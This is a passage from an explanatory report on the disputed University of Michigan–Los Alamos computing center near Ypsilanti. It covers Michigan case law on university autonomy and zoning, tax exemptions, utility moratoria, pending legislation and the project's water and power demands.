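The next one did, on 29 January 2026. Visitors walked among poster boards and talked one to one with representatives of the university, Los Alamos and DTE. They could ask anything, but could not hear other people's questions or the answers. Several told Planet Detroit that it felt like a sales pitch, and Stumbo said that residents had been asking for months for a town hall on the record. But one visitor, Norm Fischer from nearby York Township, saw some real benefit in the research and was far more worried about profit-making data centers.

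The university held public question-and-answer sessions in the township on 9 September and 1 October 2026, after it had chosen the site. Dingell (2026) had urged it to make the September meeting "a true town hall". The sessions produced some information, including Ceccio's confirmation of the 90–10 split, but many residents had come to oppose the center. At the October meeting, residents shouted down officials who explained why they needed the center and promised to be good neighbors, according to WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township residents continue fight against U-M/Los Alamos center*. The station called the meeting a "carbon copy" of the September one.

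The university says it is considering other ways to cool the computers because of what people told it about water and energy, but it did not offer to reconsider the location. In August, Regent Paul Brown said the university should "look for another spot" if the neighbors still weren't supportive after officials had answered all their questions, according to WEMU's *U-M Regent Paul Brown opposes building Los Alamos facility on Huron River* (2026).

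## Why does the university not need local permission?

Michigan townships get their zoning power from the legislature, and the state constitution puts the University of Michigan's regents largely outside the legislature's control. A township can hardly have more power over the university than the legislature does. This reasoning is probably sound for an ordinary campus building, but the court rulings leave some doubt about a building that would mostly serve a federal laboratory. The university's exemption from property tax is easier to change because it comes from an ordinary statute.

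### What the constitution grants

Article VIII, section 5, of the *Constitution of Michigan of 1963* makes the regents a corporation with "general supervision" of the university and "the control and direction of all expenditures from the institution's funds". The section doesn't mention land, zoning or buildings.

Courts read the regents' powers broadly long before 1963. According to an opinion by the Michigan Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, the state's Supreme Court held in *Sterling v. Regents* (1896) that the regents alone could decide where to put the university's medical college and how to run it. That ruling helps the university now because it is about location. But a center that would be 90 percent for Los Alamos is less clearly part of a university than a medical college is.

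In *Board Oversight of Fiscal, Personnel, and Operational Issues is Essential* (2025), the universities' own association, the Michigan Association of State Universities, makes the much broader claim that 150 years of rulings have "consistently upheld governing board authority over the entire university enterprise", and it names zoning among the issues involved. The rulings have been less consistent than that.

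### Which laws bind the university?

The Michigan Court of Appeals ruled in *Branum v. Board of Regents of University* (1966) that the University of Michigan's constitutional independence has limits. Joyce Branum and her husband had sued after a university truck hit her in 1963. The regents claimed immunity, and argued that the legislature couldn't take it away because the constitution put them beyond its control. The court rejected that argument. It accepted that the university is "supreme" in its own operation and in allocating its funds, but ruled that outside those limits the university is "not an island" and the legislature can bind it with laws for the welfare of the people.

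Lawyers call this the police power, the power to protect public health, safety and welfare. It has covered university construction before. Michigan Attorney General's *Opinion No. 7063* (2000) cites a 1997 ruling that Western Michigan University had to obey the state's prevailing wage law when it built a student recreation building. The state fire marshal can also require a university to submit its building plans for approval and can inspect the work, according to Michigan Attorney General's *Opinion No. 6646* (1990). The marshal may delegate inspections to qualified employees of a local fire department, so a local firefighter could inspect the center, but on behalf of the state, not the township.

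The universities have won cases too. In 1999 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the Open Meetings Act covered only one part of Michigan State University's search for a president, the formal meeting where the trustees finally voted (Michigan Court of Appeals, 2017). A university's independence seems strongest in decisions about running the institution, such as choosing its president, and weakest where its actions affect outsiders, as in Branum's case.

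A 1955 opinion by the Michigan Attorney General proposed a "test of exclusiveness", under which the legislature may not pass laws dealing exclusively with a university's operation but may apply general laws to it. Zoning is a general law, since it applies to every other landowner in a township. The university could reply that a township would be using zoning to decide where the university may operate, a decision that belonged to the regents in *Sterling*.

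### When does a public body escape local zoning?

Michigan has never had a law exempting all state land from local zoning, though many people assume that townships can't zone any of it. Michigan State University Extension's *State preemption and local zoning authority in Michigan* explains that courts look for evidence that the legislature meant to exempt a particular activity. If they find none, local zoning applies. They don't weigh the merits of the project or of the neighbors' objections.

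The test comes from the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dearden v. City of Detroit* (1978). The Catholic archdiocese had leased a former convent to the state's Department of Corrections, which used it to house convicts during the last 90 days of their sentences. Detroit refused permission because it had zoned the property for two-family homes. The court sided with the department because the legislature had given it "exclusive jurisdiction" over penal institutions. The justices also worried that without an exemption, one community after another would keep prisons out.

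Twenty-one years later, a township won in the Michigan Supreme Court case *Burt Township v. Department of Natural Resources* (1999). The department had started building a public boat launch on Burt Lake, with room for 50 vehicles and their trailers, without asking the township. Five of the seven justices ruled that the department had to obey the township's zoning, because a state agency is exempt only if it can show that the legislature clearly intended to exempt it. The legislature had given the department "power and jurisdiction" over public land, but the justices held that this did not mean exclusive jurisdiction.

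Ypsilanti Township officials would prefer the second ruling, but it may not help them. Both state departments got their powers from the legislature, so it made sense to ask what the legislature had intended. The regents get their powers from the constitution, so the university can argue that the legislature had no power to put them under a township's control, whatever it intended.

The township's best answer to that is a 2000 opinion by the attorney general, Jennifer Granholm. Northern Michigan University wanted new wells to water a soccer field and cool its heating plant, but had declined to get permits from Marquette County. Like the University of Michigan, it has a governing board with constitutional status. Granholm nevertheless applied the *Burt Township* test to it as she would to any other state agency, found no clear intent to exempt it and concluded that it needed the permits.

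The township shouldn't rely too heavily on the attorney general's opinion, which doesn't bind a court. It concerned health rules at Northern Michigan University, which has its own governing statutes. The county wasn't trying to stop that university from having wells, whereas a zoning board that rejected the computing center would be interfering far more with a university's plans.

### Building permits

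Giella reports that the University of Michigan is exempt from local building laws as well as zoning. The closest case is *Marquette County v. Board of Control of Northern Michigan University* (1981). A trial judge had ordered Northern Michigan to follow the State Construction Code when building dormitories, reasoning that the legislature could hardly care about safety everywhere except in student housing. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the order.

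The 1981 decision is weak support for the University of Michigan because the judges relied on a statute for regional universities, which they read as giving those universities a kind of exclusive control over their campus buildings. They didn't decide whether the constitution alone would have been enough. Granholm's opinion adds that the Court of Appeals itself later described the decision as superseded by *Burt Township*, although the Michigan Supreme Court had expressed no view on whether the decision was right.

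None of these cases involved a zoning ordinance or a building permit for land owned by the University of Michigan. The university's exemption therefore rests on an inference from the constitution, a few old rulings and long practice. The university has been buying property in the area for well over a century. In 1901, it paid the city $16,000 for a school building to use for classes, according to the Ann Arbor Observer. Most judges would hesitate to upset such long practice, even though it isn't a legal ruling.

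### What would zoning have changed?

Without the exemption, the township would have had bargaining power, though it might not have been able to block the project. Township officials said in January that the site's light industrial zoning did not cover the needs of a data center, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Revisits University Land Rights Over UM Data Center*. If they were right, the university would have needed a zoning change or special approval, and the township could have demanded conditions in return, as it did with the delivery depot in 2022.

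State law limits a township's power to block a land use. A zoning ordinance may not completely exclude a type of land use for which there is a demonstrated need, unless the community has no suitable place for it, according to Michigan State University Extension's *Restrictions on Zoning Authority* (2002, revised 2026). In the boat launch case, the trial judge found that Burt Township could make the state follow its zoning ordinance but could not prevent it from building the launch, and the higher courts affirmed the decision.

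### Why the university pays no property tax

The university's tax exemption comes from Michigan's property tax law, not the constitutional clause about supervision and spending, which doesn't mention taxes. The law exempts "public property belonging to the state", and state universities count as part of the state for this purpose. Township attorney Doug Winters complained to Truthout about the combined effect of the university's and the laboratory's exemptions: "They pay zero taxes, so all the burdens are being placed upon the township."

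Michigan has a law meant to stop private businesses from benefiting from a public landlord's tax exemption. Under Michigan Legislature's *Taxation of Lessees or Users of Tax-Exempt Property* (1953), a business that uses exempt land for profit usually pays the same tax as if it owned the land. But the law makes an exception for the property of state universities named in article VIII, section 4, of the state constitution. That section, reproduced in 50 Constitutions' *Higher education institutions; appropriations, accounting, public sessions of boards*, lists the University of Michigan first.

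This would matter most if Los Alamos never moved in and the university rented the space to a commercial AI company instead. The company would apparently owe no tax under this law for using the building, although it would if it rented from most other public bodies. The township would then have a commercial data center that paid no property tax on its land or building.

The township might still be able to tax the equipment. In the Michigan Tax Tribunal's 2009 decision in *Arena Associates, Inc. v City of Rochester Hills*, a private company ran a concert amphitheater on land belonging to Oakland University, another state university. The company had added seats, a parking lot, a sign and other improvements. The tribunal decided that these now belonged to the university and were therefore exempt, because the lease required the company to leave them behind and gave the university ultimate control.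 The company still owed tax on other items that it admitted were its own.

By that reasoning, the tax on the computers would depend on who owned them. The township could not tax machines owned by the university, and states can't normally tax the federal government's property either. A private tenant's machines might be taxable, and in a building full of AI processors they could be worth more than the building.

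Truthout describes the tax and zoning exemptions as benefits that Los Alamos gets by having the university lead the project. This is only partly true of property tax, because the federal government would not pay ordinary property tax either if it bought the land and built the center itself. The township loses tax revenue only in comparison with a private owner, such as the company that would have run the delivery depot, or a developer that built the center and leased it to the laboratory.

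Rep. Reggie Miller and eight co-sponsors introduced a bill in April to end the exemption for public university facilities used "solely to operate a data center". *2026 House Bill 5776* went to the House Committee on Government Operations. Its wording could revive the dispute over what to call the center, since the university denies that it is a data center. The bill would amend section 7n of the tax law, which covers nonprofit cultural, educational and scientific institutions, but the tribunal found Oakland University's exemption in section 7l, which covers state property. Unless the bill also overrides section 7l, the university could probably still claim an exemption under it.

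### The "Trojan horse" argument

Winters, an attorney, argues that the university's autonomy, even if it is real, doesn't cover this project. Winters called the university a "Trojan Horse" for the laboratory and told Truthout that "this is not a university project. This is Los Alamos." At the panel on the evening of the vote, Winters said that the university had gone "far afield" of the autonomy it enjoys "by virtue of being a university".

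The best precedent is a 1999 Michigan Court of Appeals ruling on a dispute between the Capital Region Airport Authority and DeWitt Township, which Granholm's opinion describes in detail. State law gave the authority exclusive control over aeronautical operations, so the township couldn't interfere with those. But the authority also wanted to develop some of its land for other purposes, and that development had to follow local rules. Although the law allowed the authority to lease land for those purposes, the court held that permission to do something doesn't make a public body immune from zoning.

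Winters could argue that research computing for the university is like running the airport, and housing a weapons laboratory is like the other development. A court that accepted the comparison could treat the plan's two facilities differently, leaving the university's 50,000 square feet exempt and applying zoning to the other 240,000.

Ceccio replied for the university at the September town hall that working with Los Alamos serves the university's own research and teaching. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, wrote to residents that month that students and researchers would be able to work closely with its scientists. Universities do much research for outside sponsors, and few people would say that a campus laboratory stops being a university building when the government pays for the work in it. This project differs in the size of Los Alamos's share, and because much of the work would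 be classified and done by Los Alamos staff.

The regents own the Textile Road land, but this gives the university only limited help because the court in *Dearden* emphasized that zoning regulates how people use land, not who owns it. The court used this reasoning to protect a private landlord whose tenant was exempt. Winters could use the same reasoning to argue that an exempt landlord can't protect a tenant whose use of the building isn't exempt. The treatment of prisons gives this argument some support, since Michigan communities can't zone state prisons but can regulate private ones, according to Michigan State University Extension.

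A court would probably also consider who controls the building. In *City of Ann Arbor v. Univ. Cellar, Inc* (1977), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled on a student bookstore that the regents had set up as a separate corporation. The regents had given it $100,000 and made every new student pay a $5 deposit, but students chose six of its ten directors. The store claimed the university's tax exemption for its inventory. The court agreed that selling textbooks fit the university's educational purpose, but denied the exemption because the regents didn't control the store.

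The store was a separate corporation partly to protect the university from the store's creditors. Justice Levin wrote that treating the store as part of the university for taxes but not for debts would be "to run with the hare and hunt with the hounds". In the computing project, by contrast, the university leads the work, would own the building and is responsible for $850 million of the plan. Taking on that financial risk helps the university legally, because the constitution gives the regents control of all spending from the university's funds.

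The university's position is weakest on its control over what happens inside the larger facility. Rohde reported that university officials admit they will most likely not know what Los Alamos is doing there. If the lease gave the laboratory nearly complete control of that facility, Winters's comparison with the airport would be much stronger. The university could reduce this risk by keeping control of the building's operation or by reserving some of the space for joint research.

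There is no lease to examine yet. A judge might well decide it is too early to rule on a building's use when the partners haven't settled who would run it. That could delay a decision until after the university has signed construction contracts, which would be bad for the township.

The argument is serious but more likely to fail than succeed. The regents' constitutional powers are broader than an airport authority's, and judges are usually reluctant to decide what counts as proper university research. Winters seems to recognize that the township's complaint is moral as well as legal. After the university announced the site in August, Winters argued that it should have consulted local officials even if it didn't need their approval, and asked, "Is there no moral authority left anymore at the decision-making level?" Michigan Public's *University of Michigan chooses site for controversial "computing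 center" near Ypsilanti* (2026) reports the remark.

### Would federal immunity protect the building?

If Winters persuaded a court that this really is a Los Alamos project, the township would face a different obstacle. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so states and townships generally can't regulate the federal government's own activities unless Congress allows it. Stronger evidence that the center effectively belongs to Los Alamos would therefore also strengthen the defense that the township can't regulate it.

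It is less clear whether the immunity would extend to a building that the federal government only leases. The immunity belongs to the government and doesn't automatically pass to its landlords or to contractors, such as the one that runs Los Alamos. A rule about how the university constructs a building also differs from a rule about what a federal laboratory may do in it.

*Dearden* is the nearest Michigan case, and it favors the landlord. Detroit argued that the archdiocese, as a private owner, couldn't share its tenant's immunity. The court rejected this in a single sentence, because zoning regulates a building's use and the state's use was exempt. The university could make the same argument about a federal tenant. But the archdiocese was leasing out a convent that had stood since 1938 and that the state was already using, while the university would be putting up a new building for a tenant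 that hasn't signed. A state ruling about a state agency also can't settle how far federal immunity goes.

The township therefore has to show both that the center isn't enough of a university project for the regents' autonomy to cover it and that it isn't enough of a federal project for the laboratory's immunity to cover it. The best time to argue this would be before Los Alamos signs a lease, but that is also when the township has the least evidence of how the laboratory would use the building.

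### Could the legislature change the rule?

Eric Lupher, who leads the nonprofit Citizens Research Council of Michigan, thinks an ordinary law might be enough. He told the Detroit News, in the story that Government Technology republished, that the constitution is "silent" on how universities and local governments should work together. He believes the constitution's protection of universities mainly covers academic matters, such as which majors they offer, and that universities have stretched it further than its drafters may have intended. Universities already follow state laws on food safety, employment and discrimination, and Lupher sees no reason why the state couldn't regulate their land use too.

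*Branum* and the wage ruling support this view, and *Sterling* is the main case against it. A law that made the university meet local standards for noise, drainage or traffic would probably survive a challenge. Letting a township refuse a site altogether would be legally riskier, because the township would come closer to deciding where the university operates, and the university would surely sue.

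Three Democratic state representatives, Jimmie Wilson Jr. of Ypsilanti and Jason Morgan and Morgan Foreman of Ann Arbor, have proposed changing both the state constitution and state statutes. Michigan House Democrats' *Ann Arbor, Ypsilanti Lawmakers Introduce Legislation* (2026) announced the package on 24 June. Wilson's House Joint Resolution X would amend the constitution to make the regents obey local ordinances and zoning. House Bills 6120 and 6121 would make matching changes to the state's zoning law and to the 1851 statute that governs the university. The bills need only ordinary majorities and the governor's signature, but without the amendment a court might strike them down.

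The Ypsilanti project was only one reason for the package. In May the university had announced that it would buy the 140-acre Concordia campus in Ann Arbor for $60 million, without public notice or discussion, according to Morgan. Morgan told the Ann Arbor Observer that the university had bought more than 300 acres in the county in two years, while the city was short of housing. In their announcement, the sponsors exaggerated when they promised to end the university's "unilateral land purchases", because the university could still buy land without asking anyone and would need local approval only for what it did there.

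Wilson is too optimistic in arguing that the university has nothing to fear from this, because a local government wouldn't object to a good plan (WEMU, *Washtenaw County legislators look to rein in University of Michigan land purchases*, 2026). Local governments sometimes reject projects that would benefit the state as a whole, because the neighbors bear most of the burden. The justices in *Dearden* worried that this would happen with prisons. But a computing center is easier to place than a prison, and the university could probably find a community willing to accept it.

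The amendment is unlikely to pass. It needs two-thirds of both the House and the Senate, then a majority of voters in a statewide referendum. On 3 June, three weeks before Wilson introduced it, another amendment, which would have changed how universities choose their board members, failed in the House by 52 votes to 54, according to MIRS's *House Fails To Pass Resolution Changing Way University Boards Are Selected* (2026). That was about 22 votes short of two-thirds. The speaker, Matt Hall, is a Republican, so the three Democrats can't pass their amendment without Republican support. In late November, Giella still described the package only as legislation that House Democrats had introduced. If it doesn't pass before the legislative session ends this month, the sponsors will have to start again in January.

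Even if the legislation passed, it would not stop the center at Textile Road. MLive's *Lawmakers aim to force University of Michigan to follow local zoning rules* (2026) reports that the rules would apply to property the university acquires after 1 January 2027. The sponsors' announcement says "after 2027", which taken literally would give the university another year. The university completed its purchase of the 124 acres in March 2026, before either date. The difference would matter if the university needed more land for the project later.

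Early in 2026 Wilson described an amendment that would make the University of Michigan, Michigan State and Wayne State follow local zoning and get approvals before starting construction. It could have covered the Textile Road site if voters had approved it in time, because the university doesn't plan to start building until late 2027. The version introduced in June applies only to the University of Michigan and depends on when the university acquired the land. Stumbo, the township's supervisor, had welcomed the earlier idea as a way "to protect other communities from going through what we are".

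## How could opponents still stop or delay it?

The proposed amendment would come too late for Textile Road. But the university still depends on other bodies for water, sewers, electricity and much of the money, and opponents have tried to use all four to stop or delay the project. The two halts they have won so far will expire before late 2027, when the university plans to start building, unless the boards that adopted them vote to renew them.

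### The halt on water and sewer service

The Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority (YCUA) serves the township, the City of Ypsilanti and several other communities. On 15 April 2026 the township board unanimously asked it to make no commitments to data centers until it had studied the effects. YCUA's board unanimously agreed on 22 April and limited the halt to 12 months. The resolution's title, printed in Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority's *Board of Commissioners Meeting* (2026), lists "High-Performance Computing Centers" alongside data centers and AI facilities. The university uses almost the same phrase for its project, so it can't avoid the halt by denying that it is building a data center.

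During those 12 months, YCUA won't issue "will-serve letters" (a utility's promises to supply a planned building), give conditional approvals, reserve capacity or commit to new pipes, according to The Sun Times News' *Ypsilanti Utility Approves Data Center Moratorium* (2026). These terms don't stop the university from building, but it would be spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a site with no promise of water or sewer service.

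YCUA is supposed to use the one-year halt to study its water supply, wastewater capacity, the likely effect on customers' bills, the cost of new infrastructure, environmental effects and emergency planning. WEMU (2026) reported that Commissioner Jon Ichesco voted for the halt with some hesitation about the deadline, but thought YCUA could "probably" meet it. After the vote, YCUA's executive director, Luther Blackburn, said staff were working on a request for proposals, which invites consultants to bid for the studies. YCUA does not appear to have announced any results since.

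### The university's legal threat

On 21 April, the university tried to prevent the vote by sending YCUA a letter in which it reserved the right to pursue "all rights and claims". According to 404 Media's *University Claims Withholding Water From Nuclear Weapons Data Center Is 'Unlawfully Discriminatory'*, the university argued that a utility may suspend service only for a real utility reason, such as a documented capacity shortage, a public health danger or trouble with financing. The university said there was no evidence of a shortage, and that YCUA was discriminating against data centers "by label rather than by utility impact" while other customers could still connect. It also called the halt pretextual, meaning that YCUA was hiding its true motive.

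The university's best evidence comes from YCUA itself. In July 2025 the utility said the center probably wouldn't strain its system, according to WEMU's *YCUA says proposed U-M data center likely won't strain water system* (2025), and its director of service operations said the new customer would help with overall costs. Stumbo, who runs the township and sits on YCUA's board, defended the halt by saying two large data centers could take the utility's capacity "just like that". But the two proposed in YCUA's area would together use only about a third of its spare wastewater capacity, according to estimates in Michigan Public's *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers* (2026).

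YCUA can point out that its staff had seen only partial plans when they made those reassuring statements, and were discussing 200,000 gallons a day. The university has since said that it could use up to 500,000. YCUA's last wastewater master plan dates from 2018, and Blackburn says that it needs an update. The halt also applies to a $1 billion commercial data center that developer Thor Equities wants to build in nearby Augusta Township, so YCUA isn't singling out the university. Bridge Michigan reports that US water associations endorse assessing data centers, although some consider the delays unjustified.

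The charge of pretext is harder to dismiss. The township board asked for the halt 15 days after it declared its opposition to Los Alamos anywhere in the township, a position it based on weapons research. Stumbo and another township trustee, Gloria Peterson, sit on YCUA's board. Winters said in April that officials were trying to slow the process until communities and utilities better understood the consequences, according to The Sun Times News (2026). A moratorium can properly be used to slow a project while its effects are studied, but not to slow it because of what the tenant does with its computers, and a judge might well find evidence of both motives here.

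YCUA could probably defend a one-year halt for study in court, particularly since the center wouldn't open until 2031 and the wait would do little harm. Renewing the halt would be riskier if the consultants had barely started, and a permanent refusal would be riskier still if they found plenty of capacity. The university has apparently not sued, and it has little reason to because the halt ends in April.

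Even a permanent refusal might not stop the project. In Saline Township, also in Washtenaw County, the state has permitted a data center called The Barn to treat its own sewage and discharge it into the Saline River, according to Dunn in *The Washtenaw Weekly*. The university could try the same beside the Huron River. But it would also need its own water supply and would risk a new fight over the permit.

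### The electrical halt and the calendar

On 18 August, a week after the university chose Textile Road, the township board unanimously adopted a 180-day halt on "major electric utility infrastructure". The halt covers equipment for data centers, high-performance computing and other heavy users of electricity, according to 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium*. The board also asked the utilities to study noise and the effects on existing customers during the halt. Winters told LeClaire (2026), in *Ypsilanti Township fight over U-M computing center intensifies with moratorium*, that the township also needs to check whether its land-use rules suit a project like this. The obvious target is the substation that would serve only the center. DTE has no constitutional autonomy of its own, but the substation would stand on university land and the university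 would pay for it, so the township may be unable to stop it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Michigan's current legislature finishes, and bills that it hasn't passed lapse |
| January 2027 | A new governor, legislature and Congress take over |
| 14 February 2027 | The electrical halt expires |
| 22 April 2027 | The water and sewer halt expires |
| Late 2027 | The university plans to start building |
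| Fall 2031 | The university plans to open the center |

YCUA would have to renew its halt once, and the township twice, to keep both in force when construction starts. Even then, crews could clear land and pour foundations, since a building site needs far less water and power than a finished computing center. The halts would matter more to lenders and Los Alamos, who would want to know that the finished building would work.

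### A statewide moratorium

Since the vote, Winters has put a lot of hope in the one-year moratorium on new data centers that Governor-elect Jocelyn Benson supports. Benson backed it in June, according to *Benson supports statewide moratorium on new data centers* (Briscoe, 2026). Benson also endorsed seven bills from Senate Democrats to regulate data centers but said they didn't go far enough, and proposed banning data centers that misuse the state's fresh water. Benson doesn't seem to have said whether the moratorium would cover a university.

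The new governor would almost certainly need the legislature's help to impose a statewide pause. In July that looked unlikely because the leaders of both chambers leaned toward regulation instead, according to WKAR's *Whitmer data center proposal echoes legislative Dem plans* (2026). That may change next year, since every seat in the House and Senate was up for election in November.

A moratorium on data centers has support in both parties. Six of the ten representatives behind a package of moratorium bills in February were Republicans, according to the list in WKAR's *Michigan House reps call for moratorium on data centers* (2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for Michigan's open US Senate seat, backed a "pause" in August, as Cama (2026) reported in *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium*. Rep. Dylan Wegela, a Democrat who introduced one of the February bills,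 didn't have high hopes for them because of the influence of DTE and the big technology companies. Governor Gretchen Whitmer has said she wouldn't support a moratorium, but she leaves office in January.

A moratorium's wording would determine whether it covered the center. Wegela's bill would have stopped the Michigan Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, from approving new "enterprise data centers". That phrase might not include a university's research center, but a bill that copied YCUA's list would. The university could still argue that its constitutional autonomy exempts it. Lawmakers could avoid that argument by forbidding utilities to connect new data centers, which would restrict DTE rather than the university. They would also have to decide whether a project the regents approved in November 2026 still counts as new.

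A new moratorium might also take effect too late. The February bills would have expired on 1 April 2027, and Government Technology said they probably wouldn't affect the center because construction would start after that. A new one-year moratorium could overlap with the start of construction. But Michigan's constitution delays a new law until 90 days after the legislature ends its session for the year, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote for immediate effect. If a simple majority passed the bill in 2027 and the session ended in December, the moratorium would begin around March 2028, when the university might already be building.

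With two-thirds support, the moratorium could begin much sooner, but most of it might then pass before construction was due to start. A moratorium from March 2027 to March 2028 would delay a November 2027 start by only four months. Opponents would get the longest delay if it took effect just before construction began.

### The state grant

In December 2025 Rep. Jimmie Wilson introduced a bill to block the state's $100 million grant, which the state had not yet paid. Chris Kolb replied for the university that withdrawing the grant before the university had selected a site would "undermine a nationally significant research partnership". The university has since selected a site, so Kolb would now have to rely on the argument about harm to the partnership. Like the proposed amendment, Wilson's bill will lapse at the end of this month unless it passes.

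Losing the state grant would leave the university short by 8 percent of the project's cost, an amount it could probably borrow. But the state controls this money directly, and the regents' autonomy gives them no right to a grant. They would have a better claim if the state had already signed an agreement and the university then met the agreement's conditions.

### Dingell's letters and bill

Rep. Debbie Dingell called the choice of site "deeply disturbing" in August, according to Fox 2 Detroit, and came out against the project in a letter on 15 September. WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township welcomes Rep. Dingell's opposition to U-M/Los Alamos project* (2026) reports that Stumbo thought the angry town hall six days earlier had influenced her. A member of Congress can't order a state university to stop building, so the letters have been useful mainly for getting answers. Dingell asked about the source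 and status of Los Alamos's contribution, and Grasso's reply established that the laboratory had committed nothing. She has also asked for the full memorandum of understanding between the university and the laboratory.

On 2 December Dingell introduced the Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act, according to WEMU's *Dingell introduces "Data Center Bill of Rights"* (2026). The Office of Rep. Debbie Dingell (2026) had published a framework for the bill in October and asked for public comments. The bill would create an office in the US Department of Energy to issue permits for building and running data centers. Developers would have to disclose their expected water and energy use, pay the costs they created and go through an environmental review. The office would have 30 days to publish each application and invite local comments.

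The office would also have to refuse permits for data centers on public land, according to Davidson's *Dingell introduces Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act following public input* (2026). The center couldn't get a permit if "public land" includes land that a state university owns, but the rule wouldn't affect Textile Road if the term means only federal land.

Reporters differ on how much power the bill would give local governments. Edwards (2026) writes in *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills* that developers would need to "reach agreements" with them. That would give the township something close to a veto, since its officials have already said they don't want the university's community benefits. Davidson writes that a developer must "seek" an agreement, in which case the university could still get its permit if the township refused its offer.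 The Department of Energy would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be deciding on a building for Los Alamos, a laboratory it oversees.

The bill can't pass in time to matter this year. A new Congress begins on 3 January, so Dingell will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then be in control, and Rep. Greg Landsman of Ohio plans to combine several proposals into one large bill (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). Dingell's ideas may have a better chance in that bill, though the president could still veto it.

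If a law like Dingell's took effect in mid-2027, the department would have until mid-2028 to write the permit rules. The university would probably be building by then. It might still need a permit to operate, but a refusal then would cost far more than one before construction.

### Environmental permits

Dingell also urged the state's environment department and the US Environmental Protection Agency to formally review Textile Road, according to an MLive report reproduced on VoteWiser's *Debbie Dingell* page. Environmental law is a more promising way to regulate the university than zoning, because courts have let the state apply general health and safety laws to universities. The university could need state permits if it filled wetlands, built on the floodplain or discharged water into the river.

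A permit requirement is more likely to change the design than to stop the project. At The Barn, the state limited the phosphorus in the discharge but approved the permit. Nancy Love, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, had told the department she doubted the planned equipment could reliably filter the waste. The Textile Road site covers 144 acres, and the university plans to leave most of it undeveloped, so it has plenty of room to avoid sensitive ground.

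### The threatened lawsuit

News reports up to 5 December mention no lawsuit over the center by the township or the university. Winters has named two possible claims, according to WEMU. One would seek to force a study of whether the land contains an Indigenous burial ground, and the other would challenge the zoning exemption.

The township board had already passed a resolution demanding that work stop until there were more burial-ground studies, according to WEMU's *U-M president defends Los Alamos computing center* (2026). The board has no obvious way to enforce the resolution without a court order. Such an order would lead to a study and perhaps a different position for the building. A win on zoning would help opponents much more, because the plans would then go to the township's planning commission, but that claim is more likely to fail.

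The township could get a legal opinion from the state attorney general sooner than a court judgment. Eli Savit, who has just resigned as Washtenaw County's prosecutor, becomes Michigan's attorney general in January. A legislator such as Wilson could ask him for a formal opinion on whether the exemption covers a building mostly for a federal laboratory. The opinion wouldn't bind a court, but a favorable one would strengthen the township's case. Savit has mainly described consumer and worker protection as his priorities for the office.

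The county government is unlikely to help. In March, residents asked the county commissioners to try to stop the project, but the commissioners said they had no legal authority to do so. One commissioner added that a third of the board work for the university and would have to abstain on any resolution about its finances (Meerschaert, 2026, *Washtenaw County Board of Commissioners delays vote on U-M/Los Alamos project*).

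### What could block the center for good?

At the September town hall, a resident, Shalina Nicohl Rankin, asked whether anyone on the university's panel had the authority to stop the project. She was told that only the regents could, according to Michigan Public's *UM town hall panel faces angry, jeering crowd* (2026). That would take the votes of five of the eight regents. November's election filled the seats of Paul Brown, who cast the only no vote, and Jordan Acker. Even if both winners oppose the center, at least three of the other six regents, who all voted for it, would have to change their minds.

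Congress could do almost as much damage to the plan by keeping Los Alamos out. Grasso told Dingell in October that the laboratory can't put money into the center until Congress appropriates funds for it specifically and the building is substantially complete. This helps opponents, because the center gets no federal money unless supporters win a vote in Congress. To get a moratorium, a zoning review or a new permit law, opponents have to win a vote or a lawsuit themselves. Dingell could also try to add a ban on the project to the annual law that funds the NNSA.

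But supporters have several years to win that vote, and the White House wants to spend more on the NNSA. If Los Alamos dropped out, the university could look for a commercial tenant, so a refusal by Congress might end the weapons research without stopping the construction.

The funding rule is also the best argument for asking the regents to reconsider, because the university would have to build first, cover any cost overruns and then hope that Congress paid. A one-year delay wouldn't change the rule, but it would give the regents more time to find out whether Congress is willing to pay before the university spends most of the $785 million.

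## How would it affect water, power, noise and air?

The center would affect electricity most, using about as much as 80,000 homes at full size. Its water use looks manageable for YCUA, the local utility, even by the highest estimate so far. The Huron River is at more risk from construction and runoff than from the cooling system. Noise is the hardest effect to judge, because the university has published an estimate without the details needed to check it. The university also hasn't chosen a cooling system, and that choice will affect water use, electricity use and noise.

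### Why the computers need water

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. At full size, the center would have to get rid of 100 megawatts of heat, day and night. The university plans to run liquid through sealed pipes directly to the chips to carry heat out of the machines, but equipment outside would still have to release it into the air.

Cooling towers let some water evaporate, which carries heat away as sweat does. They need little electricity but a lot of water. A closed loop instead recirculates the same liquid through pipes while fans blow air past them. This takes very little new water, but the fans and any refrigeration equipment for hot days use more electricity.

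The term "closed loop" has caused some confusion. Ceccio, the project's lead, said in September 2025 that the center would have a closed-loop system, according to the Ann Arbor Observer. But Grasso told Dingell in July 2026 that the university had originally planned to use evaporation. Both can be true, because the pipes at the chips can form a closed loop while towers outside evaporate water from a second circuit. Water use therefore depends on the equipment outside.

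Grasso also told Dingell that the university was "now pivoting to" a closed loop that would "drastically reduce or eliminate" daily water use for cooling. But Planet Detroit reported that Ceccio said at the September town hall that the university was still choosing between an energy-intensive closed loop and an open system that could use reclaimed water (treated sewage) from YCUA. Reclaimed water would spare the drinking water supply, although most of it would still evaporate.

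### How much water?

The published estimates have more than tripled in 16 months. YCUA's director, Luther Blackburn, gave the first, and the university gave the other two.

| Date | Gallons a day | Share of YCUA's spare water supply | Share of its spare sewage treatment, if none evaporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 200,000 | 2–2.5% | 4–5% |
| January 2026 | Up to 500,000 | 5–6% | 10–13% |
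| November 2026 | Up to 650,000 | 6.5–8% | 13–16% |

The university doesn't explain on its project page why the estimate of the center's water use went up. The center hasn't grown since the earlier estimate. Its planned maximum electricity demand has fallen from 110 megawatts in January, according to Planet Detroit (2026), to 100.

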